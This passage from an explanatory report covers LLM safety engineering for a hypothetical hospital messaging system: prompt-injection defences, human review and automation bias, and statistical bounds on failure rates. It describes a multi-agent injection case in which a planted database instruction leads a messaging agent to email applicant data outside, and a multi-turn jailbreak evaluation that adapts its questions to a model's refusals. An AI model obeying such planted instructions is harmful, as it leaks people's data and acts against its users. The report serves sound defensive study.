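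Li and colleagues designed ToolFence, so its lead over CaMeL needs independent confirmation. The pattern down the columns is more informative. CaMeL treats tool descriptions as trusted when it writes the plan, which would explain why a malicious description can get past it. A guarantee about the plan protects only against attacks in text that the designers classed as untrusted.

CaMeL's protection also covers only one agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested a system in which a coordinating agent, a database agent and a messaging agent each had this protection. They asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating and database agents safely handled this instruction as data. But the coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated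 the whole request as trusted instructions and sent the email. The fix is to pass instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In tests across five models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own protection, and none with separate channels.

Most of the successful attacks in those averages were on older models. Without any added defence, attackers succeeded 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the zero may reflect the benchmark's fixed attacks rather than immunity to attackers who adapt. A strong model alone may now be enough for a low-stakes assistant. Where one successful attack could kill someone, CaMeL's structural design is still worth its drawbacks, because its limit on added actions does not depend on how clever the attack is.

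These designs assume that the user making the request is trustworthy and that the danger comes from other people's text. In the hospital's version B, the patient writes the request, so a model that planned its actions from the message could be taking its plan from an attacker. The hospital's developers should therefore write the plan in ordinary code and use the model only to fill in a few values.

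Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a similar case, a chatbot that passes a patient's symptoms to a doctor and then explains the doctor's answer. They suggest forcing the model to summarise the symptoms in a fixed format with no free text, which leaves no room for an injected instruction. The patient can still cause a false entry, and a symptom that does not fit the format may be left out, so the doctor, or in the hospital's case the nurse, should see the original message too.

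### A three-layer proposal and its numbers

An organisation that combines several designs will want to know how safe the combination is. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a way to assess this. Its example is a robot in a care home. A caregiver asks the robot to visit three rooms before 15:00, check on the residents and bring water if needed, without disturbing anyone's rest.

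- The user layer checks the plan before the robot observes anything. It rejects a plan that ignores rest periods or takes a running camera through a bathroom.
- The operational layer checks whether current conditions are ones in which the robot may work. It blocks the visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way and sets a speed limit in a dim corridor.
- The functional layer controls the movement itself. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor and limits the force of its arm.

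Each layer has a contract under which it delivers its guarantee with a stated probability if its assumption holds. One layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that three checks are the minimum, because the information needed for each becomes available at a different time. The point about timing is sound. For example, a hospital that checks a patient's medicines when she writes to it should check them again when the prescriber acts, in case they have changed. But the number of checks depends on the example, since a system that only handles text has no movement to control.

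They illustrate the calculation with rough estimates, based on published results for comparable components, that the layers deliver their guarantees with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. The simplest bound adds the chances of failure, 5%, 10% and 8%, and subtracts the total from 100%, which gives a probability of at least 0.77 for the whole system. This assumes the worst case, in which no two layers fail together, so the bound is valid however the failures are related.

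Their next lower bound is wrong. It adds back a 2% chance for each pair of layers failing together, which gives 0.830. But the formula does not subtract the chance that all three layers fail together, so its result is never lower than the true probability. With their own figure of 0.4% for a triple failure, the exact answer is 0.826.

A last formula multiplies the probability that the first layer works by the probability that each later layer works, given that the earlier ones did. This formula is also exact and gives 0.857. Two exact formulas for the same quantity have to give the same result, so the inputs must be inconsistent. To match the other figures, the second and third factors would have to be about 0.916 and 0.949, but Bensalem and colleagues use 0.94 and 0.96.

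These mistakes in an illustration are easy to correct, but the assumptions are much harder to check. Instruments can measure the robot's speed and force, and software can confirm who is logged in. Nobody has a dependable way to confirm that a plan reflects what the caregiver meant, and Bensalem and colleagues list this as an open problem. The probabilities are also hard to estimate, because each step of an agent's work depends on the steps before it, and layers that use the same model can fail together. Each new model version requires new estimates. Bensalem and colleagues call the bounds a "certification target rather than deployable certificates". The hospital can use the same order of checks, but it should not present a figure such as 0.77 to its board.

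### Plausible errors within the limits

A guard can reject a dose outside a set range, but not a wrong dose within it. Suppose a tablet's permitted dose is 5 to 40 mg a day, and a patient with weak kidneys should take 5 mg. The guard blocks 400 mg but lets 20 mg through.

Designers can narrow the range, for instance by requiring the dose to match the last prescription. That would catch the 20 mg, but it would also block every correct change of dose, and the model's output would no longer affect the dose. If rules could determine the right dose for every patient, the hospital would not need the model. People usually want an LLM for cases where they can't write such rules.

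The practical test is whether the organisation could accept every output that the guard permits. Parking information passes this test. The queue label fails badly, because "urgent" and "routine" are both valid outputs and a patient wrongly labelled "routine" could die. A format check, sandbox or fixed plan doesn't change that, so the hospital has to change what the label does.

The table applies the designs to the nine failures found earlier.

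| Failure | Design that limits it | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Set replies, with facts copied from the record by ordinary software | False statements in drafts |
| Omission | The original message stays open until a nurse reads it | Anything the nurse also misses |
| Wrong but plausible advice | A guard on doses and actions | Wrong values within the limits |
| Instability between runs | Several runs, with any "urgent" label taking effect | Errors that every run repeats |
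| Drift | Test messages, and a switch to manual work | Small changes, and harm before the next test |
| Obeying planted text | A fixed plan, a quarantined model and narrow tools | Wrong answers in a permitted form |
| Shortcuts | Limits that the model has no means of changing | Shortcuts within those limits |
| Errors passed between agents | Separate channels for instructions and data | Wrong data in the data channel |
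| Outage | A switch to manual work | A backlog, if there are too few nurses |

### Version B redesigned

In the original version B, a patient's message could lead through the model to a reply or a prescription that no one at the hospital had read. The redesign, which is invented like the rest of the example, cuts that path in six ways:

1. Every message joins the nurses' queue in order of arrival and stays open until a nurse reads it. The model can move a message forward, but cannot move it back or close it.
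2. Nurses alternate between the messages that the model has moved forward and the oldest of the others. A flood of false alarms can then roughly double the wait for the other messages, but no more.
3. If a patient asks for tablets, the model can only pick a medicine from her current list or answer "none". Software then shows her a fixed renewal form. If she confirms, the guard runs its checks and passes the request, with any warnings, to a prescriber. The renewal tool can no longer issue anything.
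4. The model cannot write to patients. It can choose from 30 set replies on matters such as parking, and each one adds that no nurse has read the message yet and explains what to do in an emergency. Software holds the reply for 15 minutes and cancels it if the patient writes again.
5. The model that chooses medicines and set replies sees only the message and the list of medicines. A separate model drafts answers for the nurse as plain text and may read the letters in that patient's record. Neither has internet access or keeps any memory between messages.
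6. If the model's answer is late or malformed, the software moves the message forward. In an outage, this happens to every new message, so they stay in order of arrival.

The man who wants extra sleeping tablets can now achieve very little by hijacking the model. At best, he gets a form that he could have opened himself, and a prescriber then sees a warning that his last supply should not have run out.

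Suppose the model makes its worst mistake on the message from the man with the heavy arm, leaving it where it is in the queue and choosing the reply about parking. A nurse still reads the message in its turn. The man may wait somewhat longer than he would have without the model if it has moved many other messages ahead of his, and a quick reply about parking might make him feel that someone has dealt with his complaint. The emergency advice in the reply reduces that danger but does not remove it.

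The redesign gives up most of the staff savings that made version B attractive. Nurses still open all 550 messages a day, which took 27 hours at three minutes each. If drafts and set replies save one minute per message, the group gets back about nine hours a day. The redesign also keeps enough nurses on the messages to continue when the model is off. Government advice to keep agents away from sensitive data would still count against the design, since even a request for tablets is medical information. The group could follow that advice by dropping the set replies and the medicine picker, which would leave version A with a safer queue and an ordinary renewal form.

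## When human review counts as a safeguard

Both versions of the hospital's system now depend on nurses to notice errors the software misses. Many organisations likewise approve an LLM for risky work because a person will check its output. Human review means that a person examines the output before it takes effect or soon after. Like any other component, that person has a failure rate. The most useful measure is the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer notices and stops.

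Automation bias and approval fatigue can make the catch rate very low. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other information contradicts it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

### Approval, supervision and no review

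In August 2026, the NCSC published interim advice on agents. According to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, it distinguishes three arrangements:

- With a human in the loop, people approve each action before it happens.
- With a human on the loop, people monitor the system and can intervene.
- With a human out of the loop, nobody reviews what the system does.

The NCSC wants human oversight for higher-risk activity. According to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026), this involves named people responsible for the agent, real-time monitoring and the ability to intervene.

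Supervision protects people only if the supervisor has time to notice harm developing, decide what to do and act before the harm is done. A nurse who watches an agent send replies, for example, can stop only the next reply, because the earlier ones have already been sent.

One system can have different human review arrangements for different outputs. In version A, a nurse approves the drafts but not the labels, so her approval doesn't protect the patient from a wrong label.

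### Approving requests all day

The largest test of approval fatigue comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which used to ask users for permission before running most commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so that figure proves little by itself. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

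Anthropic ran this study to support a product, an automatic check that replaces most permission requests and blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had none of their own files at risk in the test environment, so developers may do better on real projects. Still, the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the danger was visible in plain text.

Keeping human approval alongside the automatic check would have added almost no protection in this test. The testers stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check let through.

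Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them for whole tasks, but only 3% of single commands. Some of the rejected plans were probably matters of taste, but the difference suggests that people review an occasional large decision more carefully than one of many small ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

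Clinicians have more training than most reviewers, and some trials have tested them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got the advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases.

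Physicians who received unaltered AI advice scored 84.9%, while those whose advice contained planted errors in half of the cases scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 points after adjustment, and was probably about twice as large on the cases with errors. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether such unreliable advice is worse than none.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On mammograms with a wrong suggestion, the accuracy of the least experienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of the most experienced from 82.3% to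 45.5%. A product that is wrong 30% of the time would be unusually bad, but readers might be even less prepared for rarer errors.

Some results are much more encouraging. In the randomised trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists read samples with and without an AI that classifies images. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and in 12 of those 120, or 10%, the pathologists' reading got worse because they adopted its wrong prediction. Those 12 were 0.2% of all readings. To calculate a catch rate, an organisation has to divide by the number of wrong outputs, because a rate per reading mostly reflects how accurate the AI is.

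Review also works well when the reviewer already knows what the text should contain. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who checks her own dictation can compare it with what she remembers saying. Omissions are still hard to find because nothing on the page draws attention to them.

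Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for automation bias in a real-world randomised trial. They trained a classifier to distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not, and it did little better than chance. They consider this compelling evidence that physicians were not simply adopting the chatbot's text. But the notes could also be similar because physicians ignored the chatbot, and the comparison doesn't show what physicians would have done with a dangerous suggestion.

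### Whether the pair does better than the model

A person who reviews a model can also make its results worse. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments, most of them with older kinds of AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23). The pair beat both when people were better than the AI (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

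Newer models have not changed this pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and obtained 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (−0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but this finding is exploratory. The researchers audited only small samples of the agents' work.

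These results are averages over tasks as different as creative writing and diagnosis, so they do not show how often a reviewer stops a rare, lethal mistake. A hospital might reasonably accept slightly worse drafts on average in exchange for fewer deaths. But the results undermine the assumption that adding a nurse can only help. If the model became better than the nurses at recognising urgent messages, a nurse who could downgrade messages as well as escalate them would sometimes cancel a correct warning.

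The rule suggested for repeated runs of the model would prevent this if it also covered the nurse's judgement, so that an "urgent" label from any run or from the nurse took effect. It would also cause more false alarms.

### When the model checks the person

A model can also review a person's work. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, an LLM tool that checks the work of clinicians at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Most of these clinicians are clinical officers with three years of training and a one-year internship. When a clinician finishes a field in the patient's record, such as the diagnosis, the model reviews the record so far. A green tick means that it found nothing of concern, and a yellow bell offers advice that she may ignore. She has to acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but she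 still makes the decision.

Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians in 15 clinics and compared 39,849 visits. Independent physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer for every 14 visits. Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm.

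OpenAI funded the study, and its staff helped write it. The raters saw only the records, so some of the improvement may have come from better notes rather than better care.

More of the evidence on patients comes from a later randomised trial of almost the same tool, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues. It enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the result was compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. Records, diagnoses and treatment plans were better with the tool. On this evidence, any benefit to patients is probably small.

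The clinicians in this trial often made too little use of good advice. Experts examined 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918. The clinicians followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the experts considered 716 of these decisions unjustified.

Penda had found the same problem in the first month of the earlier rollout, when clinicians with the tool left almost as many serious alerts unresolved as those without it. It then arranged peer coaching and showed each clinician how they compared with the others, and the share of unresolved alerts fell. The later trial added no such measures, which may partly explain its weaker result.

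This arrangement is safer than asking a person to check the model, because a missed alert leaves the patient with the care the clinician would have given anyway. That advantage shrinks if clinicians start to rely on the tool. Before Penda added the green tick, some clinicians waited to see whether an alert was coming, so they were already adjusting their work to the tool.

### Losing the skill to review

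A reviewer who rarely does the work herself may become worse at spotting mistakes in it. *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 endoscopists who had started to use AI during colonoscopies. They found at least one growth that can turn into cancer in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. Unlike a language model, which writes text, the AI marked suspicious areas on a screen.

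Penda's clinicians seemed to move the other way. During the first study, the share of their visits in which the tool's initial response was red fell from 45% to 35%. They may have learned better medicine, or partly learned to write records that the tool was less likely to rate red. Penda's clinicians had to reach their own judgement before the model commented on it, which could plausibly explain the difference, but nobody has tested this by comparing the two arrangements over several years.

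### Six conditions for the nurse's review

The evidence suggests that review needs the six conditions in this table. The examples apply them to version A and are invented.

| Condition | How version A could fail to meet it |
|---|---|
| Time | The nurse has one minute for a message that needs three |
| Independent information | She sees the draft but not the patient's record |
| Skill | She joined after the model arrived and has only ever edited drafts |
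| Authority to refuse | Her manager asks why she rejects more drafts than her colleagues |
| A tolerable volume | She is on her hundredth draft of the shift |
| Visible errors | A draft leaves out a symptom, and the rest of it reads well |

The conditions affect each other. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts used AI support to estimate the share of tumour cells in samples. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in about 7% of 560 assessments. The rate was similar with and without time pressure, but the experts' estimates were further from the truth when they had to hurry. Inexperience also matters more when checking is difficult. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, juniors and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, and people defer more when the output is harder to check independently.

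### Designing the nurse's job

The hospital can build four rules into version A. The figures in them are invented.

**The nurse records her own judgement first.** The software shows her the patient's whole message without the label or the draft. She marks it "urgent" or "can wait" and types a few words about what the reply must cover. The draft appears only after she has done this. If she has typed "heavy arm" and the draft covers only parking, the omission is easy to see. If she has missed the arm and the model has not, the model's label alerts her, much as AI Consult would. At 20 seconds a message, this takes about three hours of nursing time a day.

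Having reviewers answer before they see the model's output does not eliminate automation bias. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone and then saw an LLM's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. But when a physician was initially right and the LLM was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time.

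It is also unclear whether committing first gives better decisions than seeing the AI's opinion first. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which both orders improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources. The stronger argument for the rule is that it records what the nurse thought before the model could influence her. The clinical safety lead can compare the nurse's judgements with the labels and learn when the model was wrong, which the original design did not allow.

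**The source appears beside the claim.** If a draft mentions a blood test, ordinary software finds the patient's latest result and shows it next to that sentence. If the patient has had no test, the space is empty and the reviewer can easily see that the model made it up.

The model should not choose the source, because evidence that only seems to support an answer can make review worse. In Chanda and colleagues' study, when physicians were right and the LLM was wrong, the physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the LLM's citations supported the LLM's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. These groups are small, but the difference is large.

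Explanations from the model have mixed effects too. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. A warning from a separate system may be more useful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a second trial, in which Qazi and colleagues again planted errors in three of six cases. Some of the 72 physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light based on three other LLMs' ratings of each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show which of the two additions helped.

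**The group plants known errors.** Twice a day, the software inserts a fictional patient's message with a flawed draft reply, such as one that gives the wrong dose or ignores a symptom. If the nurse approves the draft, the software blocks it and tells her about the mistake. Nurses should know about the tests, and managers shouldn't use the results to punish anyone, or staff will soon share tips on recognising the fakes. The flaws should resemble mistakes the model has made, because obvious ones would inflate the catch rate.

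After seven weeks, the group would have about 100 results. If nurses caught 90 of the errors, the true catch rate for errors of that kind would probably be between 82% and 95%. The rate may be lower for the model's own mistakes, since a nurse and a model can miss the same things.

**Each review session has a limit.** A nurse might handle at most 40 messages, about two hours' work, before changing tasks. The 550 daily messages would then need 14 sessions. The limit of 40 is only a starting point, and the group would use the planted errors to check whether the catch rate drops towards the end of a session. If too many messages arrive, the group should bring in more nurses instead of asking the same ones to read faster.

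Drafts that nobody needs also use up attention. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 healthcare staff in New York, who used only 19.4% of the drafts they received. The system had written a draft for every message, including the 80% that got no reply. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 patient-doctor conversations, which concluded that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply. The hospital can't assume that drafts will save a minute per message, as its staffing estimate did, so it should time nurses replying with and without them.

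The group could also switch the drafts off for one shift a week to maintain the nurses' skills. That would double as practice for an outage and show how long the work takes without the model.

None of these rules helps a message that is waiting in the wrong queue, so version A also needs the queue from the redesigned version B. For the drafts, the group should give the nurses' review only as much credit as its measured catch rate justifies, and no credit until that rate has been measured. If the nurses catch 95% of wrong doses but only half of the omitted symptoms, the model could keep drafting replies about medicines, while nurses write the replies to any message that mentions a symptom.

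## Estimating the residual risk

The hospital group has a design and now needs to estimate how many urgent messages will still reach a nurse too late. Tests can measure a failure that happens a few times in every hundred messages. They are much less useful for very rare failures, and they can't predict how often someone will attack the system.

Under the redesigned queue, every message waits in order of arrival, and the model moves forward those it classifies as urgent. A miss is an urgent message that the model leaves in its place. Suppose the group tests the model on 500 past messages that nurses judged urgent, and it misses ten, or 2%. (All the hospital's figures are invented.) At that rate, 2,000 urgent messages a year would mean 40 misses, but the test could well have found six misses or fifteen with a different 500 messages.

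### From a test to an upper bound

The simplest case is a test with no failures. If each message has the same probability p of a miss, and the results are independent, the probability of no misses in n messages is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually reject values of p that would make this probability less than 5%, so the highest rate still compatible with the test is the solution of (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

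By the rule of three, if there are no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For 300 messages with no failures, the bound is about 1%. If only 30 of those messages came from pregnant patients, the bound for that group is about 10%, so a perfect score on a small group is weak evidence of a low failure rate.

The 95% describes the method, so an assessor who used the method for many systems would set the bound too low in at most 5% of cases. It does not mean that this model's failure rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound. That probability would also depend on what the assessor believed before the test.

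When a test does find failures, assessors can use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, set out its equations. Let X be the number of failures in n independent trials, each with failure rate p, so that P(X = k) = C(n,k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. If the test found x failures, the two limits for a 95% interval are:

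- the upper limit, the value of p for which P(X ≤ x) = 0.025
- the lower limit, the value of p for which P(X ≥ x) = 0.025

For ten misses in 500, the limits are 0.96% and 3.65%. The hospital should therefore expect between 19 and 73 misses a year before any other safeguard acts. Forty is the best single estimate, but a cautious planner would use 73.

With no failures, the upper limit of this two-sided interval is about 3.7/n, slightly higher than the 3/n given by the rule of three, because only half of the 5% error probability is assigned to the upper limit. Anyone comparing figures from two suppliers should check that both used the same kind of bound.

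Nazeri and colleagues also show that this method struggles with rare harm because its lower limit stays at zero until the first failure turns up, and then jumps. Their alternative searches the tree of possible answers to one prompt for harmful ones and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. The total can't exceed the true probability of harm, so it is a guaranteed lower bound for that prompt. The method can prove that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, because the search may miss harmful answers. It also uses the model's internal workings, which a supplier's customers can rarely see.

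### Testing whole conversations

Patients often write more than once, and a model can handle each message well but fail on the sequence. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) extends exact intervals to conversations. Its framework, C3LLM, estimates how often a model gives dangerous help over several turns, for example by explaining how to make a poison.

For each dangerous goal, they built a set of 100 related but less harmful questions and linked those with similar meanings. They defined several ways of drawing a sequence of questions from this network. One drew questions at random, sometimes with a known trick for getting round refusals. Another followed the links towards the dangerous goal. A third moved closer to the goal when the model answered and moved away when it refused. They drew 50 conversations for each combination of goal and method, had GPT-4o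 judge the answers, and calculated a Clopper-Pearson confidence interval.

On the cybercrime goals, Amazon's Nova Premier had a typical interval of 0 to 7.1% with two of the methods. No failures in 50 conversations gives that interval, so even a perfect result in so small a sample could not rule out a failure rate of one in 15. DeepSeek-R1's typical interval was 72% to 94% with random questions. Claude Sonnet 4's was 3% to 21% with random questions but 20% to 47% when the questions adapted to its refusals. Newer models have replaced these, but the large difference between methods is a general problem. Each interval applies only to conversations sampled in the same way.

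The hospital should therefore draw its test cases from real correspondence and keep each patient's messages together. Otherwise the test would miss failures in which the label from a patient's first message carries over to the second.

Using an LLM as the judge adds another source of error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that LLM judges overrate models that are less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. If the hospital used a second LLM to decide which test messages were urgent, and it overlooked five of the ten urgent messages that the first LLM missed, the group would count only five misses. Nurses should decide which test messages are urgent, ideally two for each message.

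### Trials that are not independent

Both formulas assume independent trials. Suppose the group has only 300 urgent messages and asks an LLM to write ten versions of each. If the test on the resulting 3,000 messages produces no failures, the upper bound appears to be 0.1%. But if the model treats all ten versions of a message alike, the test contains only 300 independent trials and the bound is 1%. Using messages from a single winter, or many from the same few patients, causes a milder form of the same problem.

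In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) studied a nuclear plant's protection system and found that assuming that tests are statistically independent can make an assessment extremely optimistic. Software with an undesirably high failure rate can still be very likely to pass a long series of related tests. Their companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describes cases in which a perfect record should give less confidence than a record with a few failures. A perfect record might mean that the software is excellent, or that the tests kept repeating the same easy case.

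The hospital cannot correct for this exactly, but it can spread the test messages over several years, clinics and kinds of illness, use only one conversation per patient, and treat its calculated bound as the most optimistic one the evidence supports.

### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Aviation engineers often aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing this would take about 3 billion failure-free hours by the rule of three, or roughly 340,000 years with one copy of the system. Braband and Schäbe's figure of 300 million failure-free hours for SIL 4 fits the same rule.

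In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli examined the ways around this problem. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. On average, testers would wait more than a million years to see a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

Repairing faults and extrapolating from the improvement doesn't help much either. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to data from six programs whose developers had removed one bug after another. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last bug that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing, depending on the program.

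In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. An assessor whose sole evidence is t hours without a failure should give the system only about an even chance of surviving another t hours. A year without a failure therefore supports a fairly confident prediction about the next month, but provides almost no information about the next thousand years. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 also recognises the difficulty, although it highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level.

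The hospital's aims are far more modest. To show a miss rate below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 urgent messages without a miss, which is 18 months of traffic. A single miss would raise the number needed to about 4,700, and two misses to about 6,300. The model would also need a true miss rate far below 0.1% to have a good chance of passing. Even at 0.02%, it would miss at least one of the 3,000 messages about 45% of the time.

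The group can test faster by using its archive. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that testing becomes practical when a system gets few inputs in real use and testers can run them quickly. An LLM could relabel several years of urgent messages in a day. But few messages have a known right answer, and the archive's labels are misleading because messages were marked urgent only if somebody recognised them as urgent. A message like the one about the heavy arm may still be filed under parking. The group could look up patients who needed emergency care within a few days of writing and have nurses reread their messages. This would probably lower the model's measured performance but make the risk estimate more accurate.

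### Multiplying through the layers

Other safeguards can catch some of the model's misses, so the hospital does not need a very low miss rate from the model alone. In chemical plants, engineers estimate the combined effect of safeguards with layer of protection analysis. They multiply how often something goes wrong by each safeguard's probability of failing when needed.

Suppose a controller lets a tank overfill once in ten years. An operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten, and an automatic valve fails to close one time in 100. The tank should then overflow once in 10,000 years (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year). This estimate holds only if the safeguards fail independently of each other and of the original fault. If the controller, the alarm and the valve all rely on the same level sensor, one broken sensor makes all three fail, and the tank overflows about as often as the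 sensor breaks.

The hospital plans two safeguards after the model. The first is a keyword guard, ordinary software that moves a message forward if it contains a phrase such as "chest pain". It catches half of the urgent messages that the model missed. The second is a nurse who, every hour, skims the messages that have not been moved forward and catches 60% of the urgent ones. The table starts from both the best estimate and the upper bound of the model's miss rate.

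| Urgent messages a year | Best estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| The model misses | 40 | 73 |
| The guard also misses | 20 | 37 |
| A nurse who catches 60% also misses | 8 | 15 |
| A nurse who catches 20% also misses | 16 | 29 |

In the last row, the nurse is misled by the same messages as the model. Both can easily overlook a symptom mentioned after three paragraphs about parking, for example. The calculation should therefore use her catch rate on messages that the model and the guard have both missed. If that rate is only 20%, the estimate doubles from 8 to 16. The group might well get 60% or more if it measured her catch rate on a random selection of urgent messages, because most of them are easy.

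The guard's catch rate needs the same treatment. The guard might recognise 80% of all urgent messages and still catch few of the model's misses, because the messages it recognises, such as those that say "chest pain", may be ones the model would usually get right anyway. The group's estimate of one half is also based on only ten misses, of which the guard caught five. The exact 95% confidence interval for that rate is 19% to 81%. The upper-bound column ignores this uncertainty, so the true residual risk could be higher than the column shows.

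The group can avoid multiplying doubtful numbers by testing the whole system at once. If it put 500 urgent messages through the model, the guard and the nurse together, and two got past all three, the interval would be 1 to 29 misses a year. That is wide, but calculating it doesn't require assuming that the safeguards fail independently. The test messages should be mixed in with ordinary ones, because otherwise the nurse will check them more carefully than usual.

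Not every missed message harms a patient. If one in ten of the resulting delays led to death or lasting harm, 8 misses a year would mean about four such cases every five years, and 16 would mean about eight. Doctors would have to estimate that proportion from patients' records, and it may be the least certain number in the calculation.

### Why a second model earns little credit

If a second LLM also missed 2% of urgent messages, and its misses were independent of the first model's, adding it would cut the 40 misses a year to fewer than one. Engineers once had similar hopes for N-version programming in ordinary software, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote.

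Knight and Leveson tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random cases. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because different programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. On some inputs, eight versions failed at once.

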